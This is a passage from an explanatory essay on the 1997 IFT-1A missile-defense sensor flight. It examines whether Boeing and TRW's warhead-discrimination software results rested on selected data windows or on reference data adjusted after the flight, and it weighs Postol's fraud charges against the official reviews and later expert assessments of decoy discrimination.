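| 22 August 1997 | Main report | Hot detectors, a noisy power supply, many false alarms, and signals lost while the rocket turned |
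| 11 December 1997 | Briefing charts | A decoy's rise in rank near the end, a low probability of detection, inconsistent calibration, and low confidence in identifying two objects |
| 1 April 1998 | Revised addendum | The use of only about a third of the signals, the matching cut in the reference data, and the failure of a module meant to fill gaps in the signals |

The decoy's rise belongs under the December briefing, where the printed GAO report lists it, and this matches the auditors' narrative. The web text of the report lists it under April.

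More than seven months passed between the first claim that the software had succeeded and the first written statement that the claim was based on a third of the signals. The contractors made that statement in an addendum they wrote in response to questions from the Pentagon's criminal investigators, the government's project office, and Nichols Research, a company that helped the office monitor Boeing.

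Officials at the project office and Nichols told GAO that the contractors had disclosed everything orally in late August 1997. If so, the government knew about the missing signals within days of the main report. But neither the officials nor the contractors could produce any record of the conversation, and the project office did not tell anyone else in the Defense Department about the problems.

Ghoshroy did not believe the conversation had taken place. According to his letter, only one Nichols manager knew of it. A Nichols trip report showed that when Nichols asked Boeing on 28 August about open questions from an earlier meeting, Boeing referred it to the August report for answers. In March 1998 Nichols was still complaining that Boeing had not explained "significant differences" between the two August documents. A project official told the auditors that this complaint was a formality and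 that the answers had already arrived by e-mail, but GAO never obtained the e-mails.

Ghoshroy also doubted that the December briefing had reached the right people. The contractors presented the charts at a meeting about targets for a later flight, where a different support company represented the government. The project official responsible for Boeing's contract recalled only seeing similar charts. Ghoshroy was a dissenter with a grievance against GAO's management, which denied his broader charge that it had suppressed evidence of misconduct. But the documents he cites are hard to reconcile with a complete disclosure in August, and nobody has produced a document that supports one.

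### How the choice of seconds could produce a result

A hypothetical calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose that discrimination software is useless and ranks nine objects at random. An analyst divides a flight into five time windows, and the ranking in each window is independent of the others. In any one window, the warhead has a 1 in 9 chance of coming first, or about 11 percent. The chance that it fails to come first in all five is (8/9)⁵, or about 55 percent. The chance that it comes first in at least one is therefore

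1 − (8/9)⁵ ≈ 45 percent.

Even if the software could not tell the warhead from the decoys, an analyst who could choose which of five windows to report would find at least one in which the warhead came first almost half the time, with every measurement genuine. A reader who knew about only the reported window would think the chance of that result was just 11 percent.

There is no evidence that anyone at Boeing or TRW searched through five windows in this way. In a real flight, an object that looks bright in one second usually looks bright in the next, so five neighboring windows would give an analyst fewer independent chances than the calculation assumes.

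A fixed physical reason for leaving data out weakens the charge of selective analysis because the analyst no longer chooses what to omit. If the rule is to use only signals recorded after the detectors' temperature has settled and before the images blur, one window remains, and useless software again has an 11 percent chance of success. Ideally, engineers write down the rule before they see any rankings. A rule written later can still be sound if it depends on something others can check, such as the temperature record, and not on which object the software ranked first.

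The cut at the beginning of the 1997 flight meets this standard fairly well, but the cut at the end does not, because the contractors stopped several seconds before either physical reason applied. They also changed the window between analyses. The engineering team noted that the analysis of 22 August covered a shorter period than the one Boeing and TRW had presented nine days earlier. The team agreed with TRW's result, but this does not show whether the window was fair, because the team worked from the same third of the signals, which Boeing and TRW had already processed.

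Even so, nobody has shown that another reasonable window would have given a different result. The software ranked the mock warhead first in the 17 seconds and in the 7 that followed and, by TRW's unpublished account, in the expanded set of signals. The evidence supports the lesser criticism that the contractors' first reports left out a sign that the software's choice was becoming less certain.

That sign was worth reporting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gives the warhead a 60 percent probability and the nearest decoy 10 percent, then a few seconds later gives them 40 and 35 percent. The warhead ranks first both times, but an engineer preparing for an intercept would want to know about the change. Boeing and TRW evidently thought so too, because in the December briefing they warned that if the same object's rank began to rise in the first planned intercept test, the software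 could select it as the target. By then TRW had changed the model that generated its reference data, and with the new data the software gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it.

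## How much the software was told in advance

TRW's change to the model behind its reference data may have been an ordinary correction, or it may have fitted the software to one mock warhead on one flight. Knowing how much the software depended on information engineers gave it about the objects beforehand helps in judging which is more likely.

Information given to discrimination software in advance is called prior knowledge, and all such software needs some. The danger is circular evaluation, which means judging a classifier (a program that sorts objects into types) using information taken from the test cases themselves. If a teacher copies the answer key from one pupil's paper, that pupil will score 100 percent regardless of how much they know.

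### From simulation to ranking

TRW's method, as Godfrey describes it, had three steps:

1. Engineers calculated the signature that each object should produce, using physics and what they knew about the object. They knew many of its characteristics only roughly, so they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with varying values.
2. They reduced each simulated signature to a few features. For each object they worked out the average of every feature, how widely it varied, and whether the features tended to rise and fall together. These figures were the reference data.
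3. The software extracted the same features from the measured signal, compared them with the reference data and ranked the objects. A gap between a measured and an expected value counted for more if the simulated values had varied little.

With two features, engineers can draw each object's reference data as an ellipse on a graph, centered on the average and containing most of the simulated results. The software can tell objects apart if their measured features fall near the centers of the right ellipses and the ellipses don't overlap much.

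TRW had proposed using several features. The Phase One Engineering Team, the government-funded scientists who reviewed the software in 1998, found only a few usable and used two. In the 17 seconds that TRW analyzed, only one feature was available at first, and the ranking was inconclusive for several seconds before it changed abruptly. The Pentagon's criminal investigator suspected TRW had restarted the calculation to get a better answer. Godfrey examined the contractors' data and agreed with the team that the change came from the second feature, which had just become available.

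The first two steps of this method legitimately use prior knowledge. Mike Munn, chief scientist for missile defense at Lockheed's missile company in the 1980s, told GAO that robust discrimination depends on predicting signatures and then matching measurements to the predictions. But both groups that reviewed TRW's software noted that it used all the prior knowledge available, and they cautioned that less might be available in a real attack.

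The third step also used some prior knowledge. TRW had written a gap-filling module that replaced missing or noisy stretches of a measured signal with expected values. Comparing the repaired signal with the reference data therefore partly meant comparing a prediction with itself, which could make a match look better than it was. But the module seems to have made matches worse. TRW officials told GAO that its replacement values were too conservative and fitted the reference data poorly.

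### Nichols and the perfect reference data

Nichols Research, the company that helped the project office monitor Boeing, reported on the software in December 1997. Its engineers read the code line by line and ran 13 test cases supplied by TRW, getting results close to TRW's. They then simulated other enemy missiles and decoys, for a total of 48 scenarios by GAO's count (Godfrey gives 50). The software met Boeing's requirement for discrimination in 45 of the 48.

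In the other three, the probability that the software would select the simulated warhead was too low. Nichols blamed the gap-filling module and the logic that chose the final target. It also found that the software sometimes failed to extract one of the features, and that in other cases the results improved substantially when Nichols left this feature out. Nichols warned that performance could drop significantly where that feature mattered most.

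The score of 94 percent depended on two favorable conditions, one of which was a simple threat. Nichols used only the kinds of countermeasures that the Defense Department expected "nations of concern" to have before 2010. It did not simulate the set of decoys from the 1997 flight, because that set was more complex than anything the contractors had to design for. The disputed claim was therefore about a harder problem than any of the 48 Nichols tried.

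The other condition was that Nichols gave the software perfect reference data, meaning the exact features the simulated warhead and decoys would display. In the earlier example, this is like simulating a warhead with a brightness of 10 and then entering 10 as the expected value. The reference data make the test circular, because the same description of the object produces both the signal and the expected value. Such a test can still reveal programming errors, and this one did reveal the faulty module, but it gives close to a best-case estimate of how the software would perform against an enemy.

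Real signals would have provided a check on this, because they weren't generated from TRW's assumptions. Nichols had planned to run the software on the signals from the 1997 flight but dropped the idea, citing limited resources. By then Nichols had already verified the software and obtained the raw signals. Its engineers told GAO that they lacked some of the necessary information, and that the job would take two weeks once they had it all.

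### The Phase One Engineering Team and the borrowed inputs

The engineering team used signals from the flight, but it wrote its own versions of the most important functions in TRW's software instead of running that software. It started with the signals that Boeing and then TRW had processed, which covered the same third of the data as TRW's analysis. The two features it extracted from each signal agreed with TRW's. For the reference data, the team calculated the expected features from the results of 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. Its own ranking program then produced essentially the same result as TRW's.

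TRW engineers told GAO that using 200 simulations instead of 1,000 only lowered the confidence in the reference data from 98 percent to about 96. A small loss is plausible if the concern is random error, because an average over 200 runs has about √5, or 2.2, times the random error of an average over 1,000, and both may be small. But extra runs don't correct a mistake in the model. If engineers have assumed the wrong coating for a decoy, 1,000 runs will give the same wrong brightness as 200, with less random error.

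The team confirmed that TRW's method, applied to TRW's own signals and simulations, ranked the mock warhead first. That rules out some false reporting, such as inventing the ranking. The team could not confirm that the inputs were right, so GAO concluded that the team had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim.

A team member argued that borrowing the inputs was appropriate because Schwartz, the engineer TRW had fired, had not accused the contractors of tampering with raw data or using inappropriate reference data. Walker (2003), the head of GAO, repeated this argument in a letter to Congressman Howard Berman, one of the two lawmakers who requested the audit. GAO knew of no such accusation by Schwartz before the team finished its report in January 1999.

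The argument is stronger for the raw data than for the reference data. According to Godfrey, the Pentagon's investigation also covered whether TRW had modified its predictions to match the measurements, and the team's report accepted TRW's explanations for the changes to the predictions. The team therefore knew that the predictions had changed after the flight. It could hardly have rebuilt all the simulations in the two months it was given, but the study took more than six.

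The team's most important finding was that the software was "fragile" and unlikely to work well unless the reference data closely matched the signals from the objects the attacker released. Good reference data required correct information about the targets, the sensor's viewing angle, and the timing of the encounter. The team doubted that very good information on all three would always be available.

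Yet the same report called the software well designed and said it worked properly. Godfrey thought this sentence too generous, though the paragraphs right after it listed the main defects. The two judgments are compatible, because software can process its inputs correctly and still need inputs that nobody could supply in a war. A separate question was how accurate the advance information would have to be. The Pentagon's investigator asked for the team to assess a study of "threat typing", the identification of the enemy's warheads and decoys before launch, usually by intelligence agencies. The team did not do so, because officials considered it a matter for the whole defense system rather than a software review.

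The Extended Kalman Filter, the proposed addition to the software over which Schwartz had first sued, had the same dependence on prior knowledge. A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as an object's position, and revises the estimate as measurements arrive. TRW wanted to use one to extract another feature from the infrared signal, but dropped it in October 1996 because the kill vehicle's computer was too slow and had too little memory. The filter was therefore not used to analyze the 1997 flight.

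Nichols tested the filter in November 1996 and found that it needed a lot of advance knowledge about the signal and would probably not improve discrimination. This fits Schwartz's complaint fairly well, but Nichols had built its version from documents because the project office was restricting contact with the competing contractors. In 1998, after talking to TRW, Nichols added more filters to clean up the signal first. The new version did well against the simple near-term threat, although the engineers did not fully understand why the extra filters helped, and Nichols still expected weaker results unless the target and its release were well defined. The engineering team tested its own version on one simulated object and one from the 1997 flight, and found that this version also needed good starting information. Neither group measured whether the filter would help the software pick out a warhead.

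### What changed after the flight

The contractors' predictions for the 1997 flight went through several changes after the flight was over:

| Change | Explanation | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Several ellipses moved, tilted or changed size between the two analyses of August 1997 | The gap-filling module had distorted the earlier simulations | Godfrey found this mostly plausible, but nobody reran the simulations |
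| All the ellipses shrank by a factor of about 2.5 when the contractors revised the main report | A scaling error in the first version | Godfrey confirmed it, because the simulation results behind both versions were identical |
| The predictions took in the actual cloud cover and detector temperatures | To match the conditions of the flight | Godfrey considered it reasonable for an experiment |
| TRW changed the model that generates reference data | To keep a decoy from being selected in the next test | Tests of the change were still under way on 11 December 1997 |

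Postol alleged fraud in *Technical Discussion of the Misinterpreted Results of the IFT-1A Experiment*, which accompanied the letter to the White House in May 2000. He claimed that analysts could not reliably identify the warhead even in the seconds of data they had selected, so they changed the expected values until it seemed identifiable. He compared this to rolling dice, throwing away every result except double ones, and then claiming to predict double ones. The comparison is about discarding data, so it fits the choice of seconds better than the change to the expected values.

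Godfrey found that the evidence did not support a charge of improper manipulation. The clearest case is the scaling error, which a retired scientist from the contractors admitted making. It did not affect the ranking, because the software used the averages and spreads directly and the ellipses were only illustrations.

The gap-filling explanation is less certain. The earlier simulations covered 47 seconds, including the noisy early period when the module had many gaps to fill, while the later ones covered only 23. The contractors said they had also run the shorter simulations with the module switched off and obtained almost the same ellipses, as one would expect if the module had caused the trouble. But Godfrey could not see why the module would tilt some of the ellipses in the direction observed, and said that only repeating the simulations could settle the matter.

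The model change that TRW reported in December appears to be separate from these. GAO reported in its audit that the change gave the mock warhead a greater weight, but did not describe the change itself. TRW may have corrected a mistake in how the model calculated an object's temperature, for example, or it may have adjusted a number until the mock warhead ranked first. Either would have produced the reported improvement.

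### A toy example with one feature

An example with invented numbers shows why these possibilities can't be told apart from the improvement alone. The software measures only brightness and labels each object as whichever type has the closer expected value, 10 for the warhead or 6 for the decoy.

On the first flight the warhead measures 7.5, which is 2.5 from the warhead's expected value and 1.5 from the decoy's, so the software mistakes the warhead for the decoy. The engineers then move the warhead's expected value to 8 and run the same measurement again. It is now 0.5 from the warhead's value, so the flight passes. On a later flight the warhead measures 6.8, which is 1.2 from the warhead's value and 0.8 from the decoy's, and the software fails again.

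| Warhead's brightness | Expected values 10 and 6 | Expected values 8 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 on the first flight | Taken for the decoy | Recognized |
| 6.8 on the later flight | Taken for the decoy | Taken for the decoy |

The engineers could have made the first flight pass with any expected value above 6 and below 9, so its success after the change gave them no reason to prefer 8 over the others. If they had chosen 7.5, the later flight would have passed too, by a small margin. They needed the second measurement to find out that 8 was too high.

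The change may have been reasonable, since a measurement of 7.5 is evidence that 10 was too high, and engineers who ignored it would be worse off. But the change also lowered the dividing line between the two types from 8 to 7, so a decoy that measures 7.2, which the software would previously have identified correctly, now counts as a warhead.

The decoy's measurement on the first flight would have helped the engineers decide what to correct. The warhead measured 25 percent less than expected. If the decoy also measured 25 percent less, at 4.5 instead of 6, the sensor was probably reading low, and the engineers should correct all the readings and leave the expected values alone. If the decoy measured 6 as predicted, they should look for a cause specific to the warhead, such as its coating or the angle from which the sensor saw it.

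In *A Summary of Technical Findings that Result from the Cooling System Failure*, Postol (2002) illustrated the sensor problem with a ladder of expected brightness values for eleven objects. A correctly calibrated sensor matches three sample objects to the right rungs. If the sensor responds more strongly or more weakly than expected, all three land on the wrong rungs, although the objects are unchanged. Postol concluded that nobody could identify targets by brightness in the 1997 flight, because the sensor had been too hot and its calibration was unknown.

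Godfrey disagreed, at least about the seconds after the temperature had settled. Measurements made on the ground before the flight allowed analysts to calibrate the sensor to within about 10 percent, which Godfrey considered accurate enough for a meaningful comparison. Whether it is depends on how far apart the expected values are. In the toy example, a sensor reading 10 percent low would measure a warhead with a brightness of 10 as 9, and the original software would still recognize it. After the change, the same sensor would measure a warhead with a brightness of 7.5 as 6.75, and the software would mistake it for the decoy. Moving the expected value toward the decoy's therefore also reduced the engineers' margin for error.

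### When an update is calibration

Godfrey's answer depends on the purpose of the flight. In an experiment, engineers may use what they learn to improve their model and may even try several discrimination methods on the same data, but they generally may not do so in a verification, which is meant to establish that a finished system works. Godfrey classed the 1997 flight as an experiment and accepted the updates to the model, provided that the contractors disclosed them and the model remained consistent with itself. If the contractors left out noisy data, they also had to keep enough for a meaningful comparison and disclose how they chose the data. Godfrey thought the contractors met these conditions, though their revised report could have been clearer.

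This is a fair standard for judging whether the analysts misbehaved. It is less helpful for judging what the flight proved, because officials later described the flight as more than an experiment. Godfrey quotes directors of the Pentagon's missile-defense organization who said in 1998 and 2000 that the two sensor flights had demonstrated discrimination. Others therefore received the result as though it came from a verification, although the analysis had been done with the freedom of an experiment.

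A more practical distinction is whether engineers can justify the update without looking at the ranking. The detector temperatures came from the sensor's own record, and the cloud cover from that day's weather. Clouds matter because they alter the infrared radiation from the earth that reflects off the objects. Both updates look like normal calibration, since an engineer could have made them without knowing which object was the mock warhead or how the software had ranked it. A working defense might also have this information in time, since it could measure its sensor's temperature and check the weather before launch.

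An expected value taken from the mock warhead's own signal can be perfectly accurate, but a defense could have it in a real attack only if it had already observed a warhead of the same design under similar conditions. The December change could have been either a value of this kind or a correction to the physics in TRW's model. If TRW corrected the physics, the predictions for other objects and other flights should have improved too, which an outsider could have checked.

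Even when a flight gives engineers good reason to update the software, data from that flight cannot show whether the update works more generally, because they designed it to handle that data. They can run the old data through the new software to check that they have not broken anything, but they need new data to test it more broadly.

This was a particular problem for missile defense because the program relied on simulations to establish performance. GAO explains that proving the required probability of destroying a warhead would have taken many engagements and cost too much, so contractors were to demonstrate it with simulations and use actual flights to prove that the simulations were reliable. This works only if a flight can show that the simulation is wrong. If engineers adjust the simulation to match a flight and then count the match as proof, the flight no longer tests the simulation,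 and any remaining error may carry over into thousands of further simulated engagements.

### Predicting the next test

The engineering team predicted that TRW's software would pick out the warhead in Integrated Flight Test 3, the first planned intercept attempt, even in the hardest scenario then under consideration. The team did no additional analysis, reasoning that Boeing's sensor had already observed the proposed targets in the 1997 flight and that the features recorded then would be extremely useful for building the new reference data.

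This forecast is sensible, because software that depends on good reference data should do well against objects that engineers have already measured. But the stronger the reason to expect success, the less a success would show about how the software handles an unfamiliar warhead. In the toy example, if engineers have already measured a warhead at 7.5 and fly the same one again under the same conditions, they mostly learn whether it measures about 7.5 again.

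Testers would still learn something from an intercept test if the software had reference data for the objects. In the 1997 analysis, a person tracked the objects, and engineers had months to work on the data afterwards. In an intercept test, the sensor, the tracking and the discrimination software would have to work together within about a minute, and the kill vehicle would then have to steer into the object it had chosen. A failure would also be very informative, because it would mean that the software could not recognize even objects it had reference data for.

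A defense could plausibly have seen an enemy's warhead before an attack, because countries watch each other's missile tests. But an attacker can change a coating after the last test or release a decoy that no one has observed. The team's forecast held only if all the objects deployed as expected. The team worried about what the software would do otherwise, because objects had deployed differently in previous flights.

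A program can use what it already knows about the targets and still run an informative test. It can freeze the reference data before launch, store a copy with someone outside the program, and publish how far each measured feature fell from its predicted value, not just whether the software ranked the warhead first. It can also include an object that the sensor has never observed. Readers could then tell how narrowly the software passed and whether the target was new to it.

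TRW's software never underwent the test. Boeing became the lead contractor for the whole defense system in April 1998, and before the third flight it chose Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own. The Defense Department funded Boeing's vehicle as a backup, at a reduced level, until mid-2000. The end of that funding also ended TRW's work on the discrimination software.

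## The dispute over whether the signals could identify a warhead

The more basic question in the arguments about TRW's software was whether the signals from the 1997 flight contained enough information to identify the mock warhead. If they did not, no improvement to the software would have helped.

Two types of object are separable if the measurements taken of one type tend to differ from those of the other. Suppose a sensor reports only whether an object looks dim, medium or bright, and half of all objects are warheads. The percentages are invented:

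| | Dim | Medium | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Decoys | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The best rule is to call the bright objects warheads and the dim ones decoys, and to guess about the rest. It is right 65 percent of the time. With more training examples, a model could estimate the percentages in the table more accurately, but it could not be right more than 65 percent of the time, because many warheads and decoys give the same reading. If the two rows of the table were identical, every rule would be right half the time.

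A second measurement, such as a radar reading, can raise that limit, and an attacker can lower it by making the objects look more alike. Whether the defense can tell a warhead from its decoys therefore depends on the sensors, the objects and the viewing conditions, and may change from one flight to the next.

### Postol's argument

Nira Schwartz, the engineer TRW fired, had concluded from her computer simulations that no pattern of heat, radiation or movement uniquely identified a warhead. According to MIT Technology Review's *Postol vs. the Pentagon* (2002), Theodore Postol heard her present her case and spent a few weeks confirming and extending it. His analysis is therefore not fully independent of hers, but it is much more detailed in public. The version that Postol sent to the White House in May 2000 has five main steps:

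1. The kill vehicle sees each object as a point of light. It has to identify the warhead from how that light varies over time in two infrared bands, and in visible light if the sun is shining on the objects.
2. The light varies because the objects turn as they fall. Decoys turn too, and an attacker can make even a round balloon flicker by coating parts of it differently and unbalancing it with small weights.
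3. In the 1997 signals, the variation over time had no feature unique to the warhead.
4. Only the warhead's brightness, and the ratio of its brightness in the two infrared bands, set it apart from the decoys, and only when the objects happened to face the right way.
5. An attacker could change both the brightness and the ratio with a different surface coating.

Postol concluded that the signals could not be used to identify anything, and that "no algorithm, no matter how sophisticated, can obtain information where there is none".

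For the third step he used power spectral density, which describes how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. The sound of a tuning fork is almost entirely one regular wave, so its power spectral density has a single narrow spike. If a warhead wobbled steadily once a second, its light would brighten and fade at the same rate, producing a spike at one cycle per second, or 1 hertz. Random noise spreads its power thinly over all frequencies, so even a weak wobble can stand out. Postol pointed out that this is how listeners detect submarines at long range in a noisy ocean.

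He took his plots from a redacted draft of the Phase One Engineering Team's report and found no spike for any of the nine objects shown. The warhead's curve differed from the others, but it looked like them once he rescaled it to remove the difference in overall brightness.

Postol then built artificial signals from flashes of random size, length and timing, and their spectra resembled those from the flight. When he changed the timing of the flashes, the spectrum changed about as much as the real objects' spectra differed from one another. He argued that a new viewing angle or spin rate would have the same effect. He also cited measurements published by Lincoln Laboratory in which warheads, spent rocket stages and other hardware nearly all flickered at roughly 0.5 to 5 hertz.

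### The oscillation hidden in the plots

The most detailed public reply came almost seven years later, from Godfrey's Pentagon investigation. Government scientists had written several earlier rebuttals that disputed all of Postol's allegations, but those are classified, so outsiders cannot evaluate them.

Godfrey found that the warhead's signal did contain a dominant frequency. Postol could not have seen it in the plots he had, because the redaction had removed their scales and the spike at that frequency was buried in the broad peak at zero frequency. The engineering team had drawn those plots to show high-frequency noise. Godfrey wrote that even a cursory look at the team's plot of the warhead's signal over time reveals a slow oscillation with a lot of noise on top.

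The length of the recording makes this plausible. With 17 seconds of signal, an analyst cannot separate frequencies much closer together than 1/17 hertz, or about 0.06 hertz. Suppose the warhead's light rose and fell every ten seconds (Godfrey does not give the actual figure). Its frequency would be 0.1 hertz, which is less than twice that separation from zero. On a plot that extends to several hertz, the spike would disappear into the peak near zero.

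So Postol was wrong that the signal had no oscillation. But the software could use an oscillation to identify the warhead only if the decoys lacked it, and Godfrey's finding does not cover the decoys. The contractors' reported success did not depend on any oscillation, because TRW had already dropped the Kalman filter.

Another weakness in Postol's third step is that power spectral density leaves out timing. A single sharp flash and steady random noise can have the same flat spectrum but are easy to tell apart on a graph of brightness against time. Similar spectra therefore do not prove that two signals are indistinguishable, and Postol went too far in calling discrimination from these signals "a mathematical impossibility". His argument about moving the flashes is harder to dismiss. To use their timing, a defense would have to predict it, and the prediction would depend on each object's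 spin and the sensor's viewing angle.

### Brightness and the ratio of two bands

According to Postol, the engineering team ranked the objects by brightness and by the ratio of their brightness in two infrared bands. The ratio is useful because it can stay steady while an object turns. For example, a cone might measure 10 in one band and 5 in the other when seen from the side, but 4 and 2 when seen from the nose. Its brightness falls by more than half, but the ratio is still 2 because turning the cone shrinks its visible area equally in both bands. A balloon at a different temperature might measure 9 and 6. It could be mistaken for the cone seen from the side if brightness were the only measure, but its ratio of 1.5 would distinguish it.

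This works only if the cone's surface is fairly uniform, reflected light doesn't distort the measurements, and the sensor measures both bands well. The 1997 sensor was noticeably worse in one band. If measurements in the second band were 25 percent too low, the balloon's reading of 6 would become 4.5 and its ratio would become 2, exactly the value the software used for the warhead. That error is larger than the roughly 10 percent that Godfrey thought remained after calibration, but real objects may also have more similar ratios than these two.

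Before the software had the second feature, it ranked a balloon and a light replica above the mock warhead. Postol saw this as evidence that the ranking depended on an arbitrary choice of moment. Godfrey argued that one feature was not enough. His explanation better fits the sudden change in the ranking, and it implies that the software could tell the objects apart to some degree once it had both features.

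Postol's fourth step concedes that the signals contained some information about which object was the warhead. If brightness and the ratio distinguished it some of the time, the claim that the signals contained no such information is too strong. He can still defend the narrower claim that the information was too fragile to rely on in a war, because a different angle or coating would remove it. That is nearly as strong a reason not to trust the defense.

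Postol's plots covered nine of the ten objects he counted, leaving out the medium balloon that had only partly inflated. In another attachment to his letter, he argued that analysts had removed the balloon because they could not tell it from the warhead. He inferred this from the fact that nobody had put it back, not from a measurement of the balloon. Godfrey noted that the contractors' original tracking files lacked one small, faint decoy. If that decoy was the partly inflated balloon, it probably did not closely resemble the warhead.

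Engineers are unlikely to have good reference data for a balloon that inflates badly, and leaving it out, even for innocent reasons, can make the remaining objects look easier to separate than the full set.

### The contractors, Munn and Kadish

According to GAO, Boeing and TRW claimed that the objects displayed distinguishable features in the infrared, that Boeing's sensor could collect signals from which software could extract those features, and that TRW's software could use them to identify the mock warhead. GAO stated that nobody had independently verified any of these claims, and it lacked the engineers and computers to repeat the analysis itself.

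Mike Munn, the former Lockheed scientist whom GAO consulted, took a position between Postol's and the contractors'. He thought a warhead and decoys in space probably do differ in the infrared, but that people may not fully understand the differences or may have no way to predict them. He said a defense would also need accurate and precise measurements to exploit them.

Munn's distinction matters because measuring a difference between two objects is of little use without knowing which measurement belongs to the warhead. Suppose engineers are sure that the warhead and a balloon will differ in brightness but don't know which will be brighter. If the sensor measures one object at 10 and the other at 5, the objects are easy to tell apart, but choosing which one to hit is still a guess. On this view, the physics may allow discrimination, but the reference data may not be good enough to achieve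 it.

Ronald Kadish, the general in charge of the Pentagon's missile-defense organization, dismissed Postol's allegations as "not relevant, because they concern a kill vehicle we did not select", according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group. Kadish also argued that critics had neglected the radars and space-based sensors that would help the kill vehicle choose its target.

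Switching to Raytheon's kill vehicle answers only part of the criticism. Its infrared sensor might have worked better than Boeing's, which overheated, but a better sensor cannot stop an attacker from repainting a warhead to change its infrared signature. The point about radar is stronger, because Postol's argument that no algorithm could help covers only what the infrared sensor measured. Two objects with the same infrared signature may reflect radio waves differently, unless the attacker has also disguised them against radar.

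### The charge of a hoax

Postol also alleged "a highly orchestrated scientific hoax" in which analysts chose favorable time intervals, altered the expected values, and helped hide the failure by simplifying later tests. Roy Danchick, a TRW engineer who had worked on the software, similarly told MIT Technology Review that the researchers had "fudged, dry-labbed, manipulated and censored" the data.

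The signals could have been unable to identify the warhead even if there was no hoax. Engineers with one flight and 60 days to analyze it can sincerely mistake a temporary difference between objects for a lasting one. A company could also manipulate its analysis of signals that did identify the warhead, perhaps to hide how narrow the margin was.

To show a hoax, Postol needed evidence of what the analysts knew or intended. His best evidence was the changed expected values and the early cutoff in the signals, but Godfrey's findings on both make this weak evidence of a conspiracy to conceal a failure.

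The official findings also separate the question of misconduct from the question of whether the system could discriminate. The FBI concluded in 2001 that the claim of altered data was unfounded, and said scientists disputed the system's ability to discriminate. Godfrey investigated members of the engineering team. He did not examine alleged misconduct by the contractors or the general feasibility of discrimination in space, and the definition of misconduct he applied excluded honest error. His decision to clear the team therefore does not show that Postol was wrong about the physics.

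Postol's record gave his technical criticism some weight. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army said that its Patriot missiles had shot down 45 of the 47 Iraqi Scuds they engaged. Postol concluded from television footage that the Patriots had almost certainly missed every warhead, and MIT Technology Review reports that even the Pentagon eventually admitted that the Patriot had failed. Philip Coyle, who had directed the Pentagon's operational testing, called Postol's analysis of missile defense the best done outside the Pentagon. But a colleague suggested that Postol might be more effective if he did not accuse nearly everyone of fraud, malfeasance or stupidity. His being right about the Patriot is not much of a reason to believe that engineers on another program had lied.

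### Expert judgment since 2000

Later assessments support Postol's fifth step, about what an attacker can change, more than they support his claim that the 1997 signals contained no information. The 2025 American Physical Society study found that an attacker could build light decoys that effectively mimic a warhead's radar, infrared and visible signatures. An attacker could also alter the warhead and vary the decoys' shapes, coatings and balance so that they all look different, which would leave the defense with no single pattern to look for.

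On decoys that mimic a warhead, the panel cites *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a study by eleven scientists, including Postol. Uzi Rubin, who had run Israel's Arrow missile-defense program, objected that the study took for granted that any country able to build a nuclear-armed long-range missile could easily design, test and deploy such countermeasures. The scientists replied in a separate paper (Dietz, Fetter and colleagues, *Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures"*).

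Rubin's objection raises the main uncertainty in applying the physics to a particular country. The American Physical Society panel acknowledges that the public does not know which countermeasures North Korea has developed, and that an attacker might need flight tests to be sure that lookalike decoys work. But it says ground tests, which nobody outside would see, might be enough for a balloon that encloses the warhead. In 1999, US intelligence agencies judged that new missile powers would probably have simple balloon decoys and other countermeasures by the time they flight-tested long-range missiles.

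Identifying a warhead can be difficult even when the attacker uses no decoys, because harmless objects usually accompany a missile. A 2010 study by JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the government, included these objects in its definition of discrimination, the task of telling a warhead apart from other objects. Aftergood (2016) published the definition in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)* when a summary of the classified study came out, and cited discrimination as one reason a comprehensive defense might be impossible.

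In 2012, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called discrimination the most formidable challenge for this kind of defense, but they did not treat it as hopeless. They recommended watching the objects for long periods with infrared sensors and X-band radars, whose short wavelengths reveal fine detail, and combining the results. The added measurements would raise the limit on how well a warhead could be told apart from other objects.

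The United States has not built that system. According to the American Physical Society panel, the country's one large floating X-band radar has too narrow a view to follow several missiles at once, and a newer radar in Alaska uses a longer wavelength that shows less detail. Current kill vehicles can receive only limited data from other sensors after they separate from their rockets, though the next design will probably be able to receive more. The panel expected the problem of telling warheads from decoys to "remain unsolved" even if a new interceptor fixed other design faults.

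Some members of the panel had already taken a side in the argument. Steve Fetter had helped write *Countermeasures*, Coyle was also a member, and co-chair Laura Grego worked partly for the Union of Concerned Scientists. But the panel also included scientists from the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, and the National Academies had reached a similar view of the difficulty. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon office that runs the program, disagreed with the panel's pessimism when the first version of the report appeared that year.

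The Pentagon's own testing office also gave a more favorable assessment, finding in 2024 that the full system had demonstrated an ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". This is compatible with the panel's view, since it may be possible to distinguish a warhead from a plain balloon when engineers know roughly what to expect, but not a disguised warhead from varied decoys.

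The Ground-based Midcourse Defense was still the system for hitting warheads in midcourse when the panel's chair gave a seminar in April 2026 (Lamb (2026), *The Golden Dome Proposal*). By then the government had set the harder goal of defending the United States against Russia and China as well as smaller powers, under the Golden Dome program, which a presidential order started in January 2025. In her 2026 American Physical Society talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, Grego argued that redirecting midcourse defenses against those two arsenals would be costly and ineffective. According to US intelligence, both countries had already been developing countermeasures to missile defense for decades by 1999.

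## Intercept tests with most of the decoys removed

The program's first three intercept tests, from October 1999 to July 2000, each included one decoy, although the program had planned to use eight. Postol alleged that the reduction was part of a hoax. Officials said it let them solve one problem before taking on the next.

A test is unrepresentative when its conditions differ from those of real use in ways that could change the result. A program can run such a test openly and for good reasons. But it is dishonest to knowingly claim more than the test showed, or to hide a condition that others need to know to interpret the result.

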